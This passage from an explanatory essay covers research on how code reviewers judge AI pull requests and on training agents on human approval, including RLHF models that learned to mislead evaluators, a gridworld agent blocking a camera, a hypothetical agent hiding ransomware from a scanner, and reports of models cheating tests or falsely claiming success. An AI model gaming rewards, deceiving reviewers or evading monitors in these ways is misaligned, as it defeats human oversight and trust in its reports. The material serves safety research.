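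That maintainer explicitly refused a change because it was hard to review, though he or she wanted the work in smaller pieces and did not reject the idea. Three cases are too few to show that this is common, but the 59 unexplained rejections could include more, since a reviewer who gives up on a large change may not explain why.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reviews research comparing code changes made by agents with those made by people. Some studies found that agents' changes were larger, while others found that they were smaller. Findings also differ on whether maintainers merge agents' work more or less often. The paper treats it as established, however, that larger changes meet more friction and are merged less often. The correlation is solid, but it does not show whether reviewers avoid large changes because they are hard to judge.

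### Who makes the decision

A merge is evidence of a reviewer's preferences only if somebody reviewed the change. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) used regressions to model whether 40,214 pull requests were merged. Agents wrote 33,596 of the requests and people wrote the rest. The researchers sorted 64 features into six families and measured how much explanatory power the regression lost without each family. Facts about the submitter, such as follower count, accounted for 76 per cent of the explanatory power for agents' requests and 69 per cent for human ones. The size of the change and its commits (the saved steps that make it up) accounted for about 4 per cent in both groups.

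The same account had both opened and merged 77.5 per cent of the merged agent requests and 57.6 per cent of the merged human ones. This was the most important fact about the submitter. Many agents work through a developer's own account, so when one account did both, the person who gave the agent its task probably also approved the result. Unlike a reviewer seeing a redesign for the first time, that person chose what to ask for and may have watched the agent work.

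The figure of 76 per cent is probably too high. The regression counts requests that are still open as unmerged. Nobody has closed those requests yet, so the variable for whether the submitter and merger were the same person partly measures the outcome it is meant to explain. This may be one reason why the estimated odds of a merge were 5,419 times higher when they were the same.

Ease of evaluation may still matter despite the small share for size. A developer who merges her own agent's work does most of her choosing before the pull request exists. If she asks for a fix, discards a sprawling redesign and submits a patch, only the patch enters the public record. The merge rate for redesigns could therefore be high even if developers discarded nearly all of them in private.

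Copilot opens pull requests under its own account, so a person or another program has to merge them. Size and number of commits were the most important group of features for predicting whether Copilot's requests were merged. However, each additional commit doubled the odds of a merge, the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers preferred small changes. Agents often add commits in response to comments, so a request with many commits may be one a maintainer thought worth improving.

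Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4 per cent of the 33,596 agent requests. Software agents alone reviewed 58.8 per cent of the rest. People visibly took part in only 15.9 per cent of all the requests, and more than a quarter of their comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check.

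Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so these figures understate human review. Human-written requests received about as little visible review as AI ones: in projects that had both, people visibly reviewed 30.8 per cent of the human requests and 30.1 per cent of the agents'. The speed of many decisions, though, suggests that maintainers did little reading without commenting. In the data that Siddiq and colleagues analysed, half of the non-security requests closed within about seven minutes, and half of Codex's within about a minute. Just 22 of 2,807 projects supplied half the requests, and one supplied 8,913, so an overall merge rate reflects the habits of a few busy teams more than the judgement of reviewers in general.

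Pinna and colleagues excluded requests that nobody commented on, but a comment from a program may have been enough to keep a request in. If so, some of the high merge rate for chores could reflect automatic approval rather than reviewers' preference for what is easy to check.

Newer records may be more useful. In a sample of GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, which is the usual rate for human pull requests. They note that Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more agent pull requests receive a human review but each review becomes more cursory.

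### Explanations that need no preference

Even where people do review the changes, a difference in merge rates is not necessarily a selection gap, because a selection gap compares proposals of equal true value and large changes may be worse. If each part of a change had a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious fault, a change with three parts would be sound 86 per cent of the time, and one with twelve parts 54 per cent of the time. Reviewers who merged 95 per cent of sound changes and 20 per cent of faulty ones, whatever their size, would merge 84 per cent of the small changes and 61 per cent of the large ones. These reviewers would have no selection gap, yet their merge rates are almost exactly those for non-security changes with the shortest and longest descriptions. If the changes with short and long descriptions were equally good, the same rates would amount to a selection gap of 24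 points.

Reviewers also have good reason to be stricter with payment code than with documentation, because the stakes are higher. Pinna and colleagues suggest that maintainers may apply laxer standards to documentation, which would raise its merge rate even if it were no easier to evaluate.

The security study offers a rough way to separate difficulty from these other influences, because it records how long each kind of request stayed open:

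| Type of security change | Median time to close | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration or compliance | 0.9 hours | 70.1% |
| Vulnerability fix | 3.4 hours | 53.9% |
| Dependency update | 4.4 hours | 65.7% |
| New security feature | 10.0 hours | 64.6% |

Vulnerability fixes had the lowest merge rate, although they closed in a third of the time new features took. If maintainers mainly refused what took longest to judge, new features would have had the lowest rate. Maintainers may have been strict with vulnerability fixes because a faulty one can leave a system exposed while everyone believes it is safe. Agents may also be bad at writing them. The evidence is weak either way, because time to close includes waiting as well as reading, and a reviewer can reject a hopeless change quickly.

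A better measure of difficulty would include the surrounding project as well as the change itself. Farrag examined 92,042 reviewers' comments on agents' code and found that at least 6.5 per cent named something that already existed elsewhere in the project, such as a function the agent should have used. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, although most of the rise was between small and mid-sized projects. At that rate, a share of 6.5 per cent would become 8.6 per cent in a project ten times as large. Pull requests written by humans showed a similar pattern. A short change can therefore take a lot of knowledge to judge. Zhu and colleagues suspected this when they proposed measuring distance in code by how its parts depend on one another.

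As with the outcome test, nobody knows how the refused changes would have worked out. With pull requests, though, researchers could find out fairly easily, because the refused code still exists. They could run a random sample of refused and merged changes against the project's tests, including tests that maintainers wrote later, and ask experts to look for design faults that tests would miss. If the results showed that reviewers had refused sound large changes more often than equally sound small ones, that would be much better evidence of a selection gap than any merge rate published so far.

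### What reviewers say they do

Surveys can ask about the reasons that maintainers seldom write down. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, put matched questions about human and AI pull requests to 239 people with experience of code review, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI requests:

| Answer | Human changes | AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
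| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Would approve mainly after reasoning through critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause a review if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

In the survey question most relevant to choosing between a patch and a redesign, Rahman and colleagues asked what people usually do when they can't verify part of a change in the time they have. More than twice as many said they would block an AI change as said they would block a human one. If they act as they say, they will wrongly reject hard-to-check AI changes more often than similar human ones. Respondents also named a limited change size as a reason to trust AI work. Still, more than half did not choose to block, and the other options included approving the change and recording the doubt.

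The survey compared human with AI authorship, not easy changes with hard ones, so it can't show how much the difficulty of a change affects approval. The respondents may also be unusual. The researchers had about 3,900 email addresses, also advertised on LinkedIn, and received 261 responses. Fewer than 7 per cent of those invited by email therefore answered, and people with strong views about AI code were probably the most likely to do so.

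As Rahman and colleagues describe it, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed revisions to code, and varied both the complexity of the code and whether a label named a person or an AI as the author. The label had no clear effect, but greater complexity made developers accept more of the wrong revisions. Reviewers who intend to block whatever they can't verify may approve it anyway, because they don't realise they have failed to verify it. Dissanayake and colleagues found something similar in their coding experiment when people took a passed check as proof.

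The engineer in the worked example with 200 plans also approved more bad plans when they were hard to judge. Detecting a preference for easily evaluated proposals would require data on the good plans, which the summary of the experiment does not include.

Practitioners describe several of these pressures in their writing. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review and had a language model label the claims in a random sample of 3,100 recent documents. They used these labels to build a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

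According to the theory, people review less thoroughly as the volume of AI code grows and when the code looks professional. As one writer put it, "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Both effects should raise approval of changes that are hard to judge, including bad ones. Writers also complained that AI code arrives without anyone who can explain why it was written that way. Reviewers then have to work out what the code is meant to do before judging whether it does so, and they take longer and catch fewer faults. Reviewers who distrust AI read more closely, which works against these effects.

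Some of the quoted writers describe other people as careless and themselves as diligent. One reports that senior engineers are "rubber-stamping" plausible code, and another says of their own reviews, "I read every line like it's a puzzle". This may help explain why survey respondents report so much caution while practitioners' accounts of their profession so often describe skimming.

On this theory, a selection gap could also arise from policy alone. Some of the writers recommend that teams let routine changes through after automatic checks and reserve human review for important ones. Under this policy, easy changes would pass more often and more quickly even if every human reviewer were impartial.

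These accounts contain arguments but no measurements. Some come from companies that sell review software, and a language model may have written others. Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as a set of claims for others to test. Having many documents adds variety but does not make any claim more likely to be true, because people who write about code review read and repeat one another.

Outside programming, *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 63 people who had tried CoSLR, a tool that helps researchers do systematic reviews of the scientific literature. AI agents propose the research questions and search terms, then summarise the papers and draft a report. The work stops at several checkpoints until a researcher makes a decision. Even so, 22 of the 63 (34.9 per cent) said they would trust the AI's summaries and reports without further checking.

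With so few participants, the true share could be from about 23 to 47 per cent. The participants had also used the tool only briefly, and they were predicting their behaviour, not reporting it. Their answer concerned the finished text rather than the research questions and search terms, which are the part of the process most like a plan. The result still matters for studies of approval records, because a mandatory checkpoint produces an approval whether or not the person has read anything. If about a third of reviewers accept whatever they see, their approvals will dilute any preference among the rest.

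Surveys can show which rules reviewers think they follow and which pressures they notice. They are a poor way to detect a selection gap, because a reviewer would have to know that a plan she rejected was as good as one she approved, and if she had known that, she might not have rejected it. Reviewers can more reliably report that they refused a change without finishing the review, so a survey could ask about the last time they did this and how large the change was.

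Researchers could also check such answers against behaviour. Rahman and colleagues recruited some respondents through projects in AIDev, where the reviews are public. With those respondents' permission, researchers could compare what each said about blocking uncertain changes with what they later merged.

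## What happens when an AI is trained on reviewers' approval

If a developer trains the next version of an agent on verdicts like those of GitHub's maintainers, the reviewers' preferences affect what that version proposes. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not have wanted.

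Suppose that engineers approve 80 per cent of an agent's patches and 60 per cent of its equally good redesigns, and that each round of training scales each kind's share of the agent's proposals in proportion to its approval rate. An agent that starts with equal numbers of both will propose 81 per cent patches after five rounds and 95 per cent after ten. Over those ten rounds, its approval rate will rise from 70 to 79 per cent, although its plans are no better than before. Real training is more complicated, but it also shifts the agent towards the kind of plan that reviewers approve more often.

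Training on approval may change the agent's bad plans too. The engineer who reviewed 200 plans approved more of the good plans when they were easy to evaluate, but more of the bad plans when they were hard to evaluate. Training on her verdicts would reward the agent for making its good plans easy to check and its bad plans hard to check.

### Errors that become harder to spot

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence of the second effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train one model to predict people's ratings, then train a language model to get high predicted ratings.

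Wen and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. They rewarded answers using two models of human ratings. They had too few ratings of programs to train such a model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in a standard set. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

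People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The table covers questions and problems that the model got wrong both times:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
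| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The trained model had learned to argue for wrong answers more consistently and to support them with more convincing invented evidence.

The wrong programs had become harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Reviewers who couldn't follow a program relied on a few tests, which the program often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier version, but it passed every test the reviewer wrote. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they were not making less effort.

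When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning in general. The programming result is weaker, because only ten students judged the programs and the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049). But it is the closest to plan review, because training on approval made the programs harder to evaluate.

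Later work found similar behaviour with other tasks and models. A 2025 experiment with shopping advice, described below, found that training on customers' immediate ratings raised satisfaction while making the advice worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites developers' own evaluations of two 2026 models on coding tasks. On impossible tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Those figures show that the behaviour persists, but not how much of it comes from training on human approval.

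### Rewarding only what a reviewer can foresee

Developers could try to prevent this by making reviewers better at spotting bad plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed restricting the agent instead, so that it learns only strategies its reviewer understands. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA differ in what each action earns credit for:

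*Ordinary: reward now + expected sum of all later rewards*

*MONA: reward now + approval reward*

Before seeing a step's results, the reviewer forecasts how much the step will help later, and the *approval reward* is based on that forecast. The agent is trained on one step at a time (myopic training), but the reviewer can look as far ahead as she likes. The agent can therefore still learn long plans, provided each step looks useful to her.

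Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns 1 point for correct tests, whether trivial or thorough, and then up to 1 more point for the share of those tests that the program passes. The best program it can write passes all the trivial tests but only 60 per cent of the thorough ones. Under ordinary training, the agent earns 2 points in total if it writes trivial tests and 1.6 if it writes thorough ones, so it learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step is trained only on its own reward, which is 1 point either way, so the agent gains nothing by choosing trivial tests.

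Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. They told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, which left room for improvement during training. The model had to write ten tests for each problem. Another language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem.

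With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but easy to satisfy, such as several tests with the same answer. It then wrote poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen. Both models tried exploiting easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this. Both methods used the same rewards and were run ten times each, so the difference came from how they assigned credit for those rewards.

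MONA can help when reviewers can't fully check a plan. The score for the agent's tests ignored coverage, as a busy engineer might, but MONA still prevented the agent from exploiting this by writing tests that its code could easily pass. Reviewers don't have to recognise the exploit, because the agent earns nothing in an early step for making a later step easier to pass.

### A camera and a blocked view

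Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in a *gridworld*, a simulated world made of squares. An agent had to push a box into a hole while a camera watched, and the task ended when the camera saw a box go in. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each move, so an honest run that put one box in the hole in ten moves earned 0.90. If the agent first used one box to block the camera's view, it could put both boxes in the hole and earn 1.75 in 25 moves.

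Farquhar and colleagues found that agents trained to look far ahead learned to block the camera, while fully short-sighted agents with good approval rewards did not. To imitate a less reliable reviewer, the researchers calculated perfect approval rewards from the behaviour they wanted, then added random errors. With larger errors, short-sighted agents failed the task more often. They did better when allowed to look several moves ahead, and even with large errors, there was some planning distance at which they did the task well without blocking the camera.

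*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from data the DeepMind team released for a neural network trained in this world. The network blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of runs with ordinary training. With MONA it never did this, and it behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent of runs.

Those agents received nearly ideal approval. Heath replaced it with an approval reward based on two simple models. One predicted whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour, the other predicted whether it belonged to the camera trick, and the reward was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it did the job properly only 11.9 per cent of the time.

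Heath doesn't claim that this run was safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Training also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. But the result shows why the gridworld's assumption of a perfect reviewer is optimistic, since an agent trained on approval that is too unreliable may be harmless only because it can't do much.

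### The excellent plans that MONA gives up

When Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human reviewer would have approved it in advance.

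MONA therefore creates a selection gap on purpose. This would do more harm than good in Go, where the rules determine exactly who has won, so a strange move that wins games must be good. No such rule exists for redesigning a payment system, so a strange redesign that earns a high score may be excellent or may exploit a weakness in the scoring. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can't always tell which is true, or even notice that they need to ask.

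The restriction is worth accepting if an undetected bad plan would do much more harm than a missed good plan. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for more capable systems whose reward hacking people might not detect, and for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak and too low in stakes to justify the loss.

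The MONA paper gives the example of an agent that has to make money using a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. The developers scan outgoing code for malicious software and penalise the agent when they find any. Ordinary training might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, the agent would get no extra reward for compressing the code unless a reviewer thought it useful, even if nobody had foreseen this way of evading the scanner.

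Under MONA, the agent still has a reason to make each step look good. In the coding experiment, a program could store the expected answers to the tests, and MONA would not prevent this because it takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues warned that letting an agent explain why a step is a good idea before the reviewer scores it can make such single-step reward hacking more likely. Since explanations can make people accept more wrong answers, an agent trained on approval might learn to write persuasive explanations instead of finding better steps.

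### How the reviewer decides what to approve

How much MONA restricts an agent depends on how the reviewer sets the approval reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the reviewer sets the approval reward | What the agent learns to propose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the step would help her finish the task herself | Steps she could build on | Excludes plans she understands but could not carry out |
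| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Steps whose usefulness she can see | Depends on her forecasts |
| Asks a research team or a prediction market | Steps that better-informed people expect to work | They may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a trick |
| Finishes the task herself in a simulation | Steps that turn out well in her hands | The agent may steer her into completing a trick |
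| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Whatever scores well in the simulation | Most of the protection is lost |
| Waits for the real result and uses it as ordinary training would | Whatever scores well in practice | No protection at all |

Under the first method, the engineer would turn down a redesign that she could not complete herself, even if she could see that it was sound. The second method avoids this loss because judging a plan is usually easier than producing it and carrying it out. Farquhar and colleagues expected the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their coding experiment. This method would still exclude a redesign whose benefits the engineer could not foresee. The third method could recover some of those plans by assigning the review to people who find them easier to evaluate.

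The order in the table is based mostly on argument. Farquhar and colleagues left realistic comparisons of the methods to future work, and Heath's short runs covered only a small part of the range.

The developer also has to decide how much work counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the reviewer to judge accurately, and safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm by itself. MONA would offer no protection against tricks inside the redesign if the whole redesign were one step. Steps as small as a single edited line would be easy to read, but the engineer might have no idea whether each one helped.

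Suppose the redesign begins with a new table for storing the status of each order. The reviewer can check the table in an hour, but its value depends on the parts that come later. Small steps make it easier for her to see what the agent is doing, but she has to forecast more often where it is going. A developer can compromise by giving the agent credit for real rewards over the next few steps and for the reviewer's forecast after that. In the gridworld, letting the agent plan further ahead tended to improve performance but also made the camera trick more likely. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the safe step for very capable systems might be inconveniently small and that nobody knows how small.

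### Judging advice by its results

In MONA, reviewers judge a step before they see what happens. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue instead for *hindsight feedback*, which shows people the likely results of an AI's advice before they rate it. In Planorama, people's choices poorly matched the plans that helped them, which is a reason to want this kind of feedback.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbots could see what each product offered, but the shoppers could not. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without a required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 product would have done scored 0.8. Another language model played the shoppers during training and rated the advice.

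When the simulated shoppers rated the advice right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training but their true scores fell below zero. One trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. When the shoppers first learned whether their purchase met their needs and then rated the advice, both satisfaction and true scores rose.

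Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the result, shoppers were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, although one gave much worse advice. They had almost no way to check what the chatbot told them, so the experiment resembles a review in which every plan is very hard to evaluate. It is good evidence that immediate approval can be a bad training signal in those conditions, though an engineer reviewing a plan can at least open the files to check it.

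Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight helps even when the AI's own model of the world simulates the results imperfectly, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the AI told the user. The chatbot then gains nothing by creating false hopes, because its claims can't change the simulated television.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight addresses single-step tricks, such as flattering a user, but can reward multi-step ones. In their experiment with loan decisions, multi-step reward hacking returned when approval depended on simulated outcomes. They prefer to keep approval based on forecasts and use other methods to help reviewers catch single-step tricks.

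Both findings can be right, because they concern different weaknesses. A shopping chatbot can mislead a customer but can't change whether a television has 8K resolution. An agent that redesigns a shop's order handling might also change the report that counts lost orders. Rewarding it in hindsight for a low count could then teach it to lose orders without recording them. If the count comes from customers' bank statements, which the agent can't alter, rewarding it in hindsight is much safer and could favour good redesigns that no engineer would have approved in advance. The choice between forecasts and results therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can influence how results are measured.

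### Ngo's objections to short-sighted training

Richard Ngo questioned the value of short-sighted training in 2020, well before MONA. His first objection was that it demands a lot of the reviewer. In ordinary training, people need only recognise a good result, and the program learns which actions led to it. To score each action in advance, they must already understand why it will work, so they may need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent. Ngo thought training AlphaGo this way would have delayed it by years or decades.

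He also argued that training an agent one step at a time does not make it think one step at a time. If its approval depends on long-term consequences, it benefits from working those consequences out. For any set of approval scores, there is also an ordinary reward that makes the same actions best:

*reward = approval now − discount × highest approval available next*

The discount sets how much later rewards count, and at 1 they count in full. In the example of the agent that writes its own tests, the approval for writing either kind of test is 1. The converted reward is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for thorough tests and 1 − 1 = 0 for trivial ones. Adding the points for the program gives 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 for thorough tests and 0 + 1 = 1 for trivial ones. The totals are equal, as they are under MONA, although this agent takes all its future rewards into account.

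The DeepMind experiments don't contradict this, because their ordinary agents received the original rewards without the subtraction. Ngo's equation suggests that MONA protects by removing the credit an agent gets for making later steps easier to pass, and that short-sighted training is one way to remove that credit. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't guarantee a harmless agent. It removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create, but a model may have acquired goals in some other way.

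Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence does not hold if an agent can tamper with its own reward. He doubted that this mattered much, because he thought an agent was very unlikely to discover tampering by chance during training. A neural network did learn to block the camera in the gridworld, but the board had only 16 squares, which made the trick easy to find. This result is weak evidence about systems whose developers have taken precautions.

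His third objection was that evaluating a plan could itself manipulate the reviewer. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a reviewer scores each paragraph by how much it will help the book sell. To score the first paragraph accurately, she has to imagine the rest of the book. If the planned book contains propaganda for AI, imagining it in enough detail might influence her to reward that plan. If she can't predict the book in that much detail, Ngo argued, she probably can't judge other complicated plans either, such as a plan for a rocket that specifies which bolts it will need months later.

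Defenders of training on approval replied that small mistakes in a reviewer's approval are less dangerous than those in a reward for results. An agent rewarded for results may take extreme measures to increase a badly chosen score, whereas one that depends on approval needs a reviewer to accept each one. The defenders also hoped that AI assistance could make the reviewer more capable than the agent she trains.

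The gridworld experiment partly supports this reply, because random errors in approval mostly made agents fail rather than cheat. But reviewers' errors are not random. Wen and colleagues found that training can exploit the particular mistakes people make, and nobody has shown that MONA prevents this within a single large step. Ngo preferred to add some step-by-step approval to training otherwise based on results. He also considered waiting until the end of a task before approving each step, which would make the reviewer's job easier but give the agent more chance to manipulate her.

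### Research that people cannot easily judge

Choosing between forecasts and results is harder when waiting for results is dangerous. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a proposal to have AI agents do much of the research on making future AI systems safe. The agents would run experiments and help people estimate the chance that a new system secretly pursues its own goals. If the estimate is too low, people may discover the mistake only after releasing the system.

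Much of this research involves what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people judge with systematic errors. For example, a safety researcher has to decide how much an experiment on a small, harmless model shows about a large, dangerous one, and can't test this the way an engineer tests whether a program runs.

Further experiments have often corrected scientists' poor judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led the field to abandon the idea. The paper argues that safety research can't rely on this process, because the decisive test of a safety claim may be the release of a dangerous system.

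Training on approval could make the remaining faults harder to find. Suppose an agent's research contains 20 obvious faults and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious faults and 20 per cent of the subtle ones. They miss 2 obvious and 16 subtle faults, or 45 per cent of the total. If training removes faults at the same rates as reviewers catch them, 2 obvious and 16 subtle faults remain. Reviewers would then miss about 13 of these 18, or 72 per cent.

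In this example the research has improved, since reviewers miss fewer faults than before. But they are more likely to miss each fault that remains, so they will be too confident if they estimate quality from the faults they find. They would catch about 5 faults instead of 22, a fall of 77 per cent, while the total fell by only 55 per cent. If training also turned obvious faults into subtle ones, as seems to have happened with the programs that Wen and colleagues studied, reviewers could miss more faults than before training.

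The paper gives other reasons why AI research may be harder to review than human research. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a file a name that lets the model under test detect that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more work than people have time to read. Several studies may also depend on the same mistaken assumption.

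This argument is about future research programmes, and the paper does not measure how often such errors go unnoticed. It proposes two ways to train agents for these tasks without relying on people's flawed verdicts. Developers could train agents on related tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over, or use AI assistance to improve the verdicts. Both are hard to validate, because someone still has to recognise good work on the difficult task.

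The paper suggests testing such methods on research questions whose answers experts already know but the agents and reviewers do not. Non-experts could judge an agent's research with different kinds of help, and experts could then count the errors the non-experts missed. Researchers could use the same design to test the effect of training on approval. They would train one agent on the non-experts' verdicts and another on the experts', then see whether the first agent proposed fewer of the good plans that only experts could recognise.
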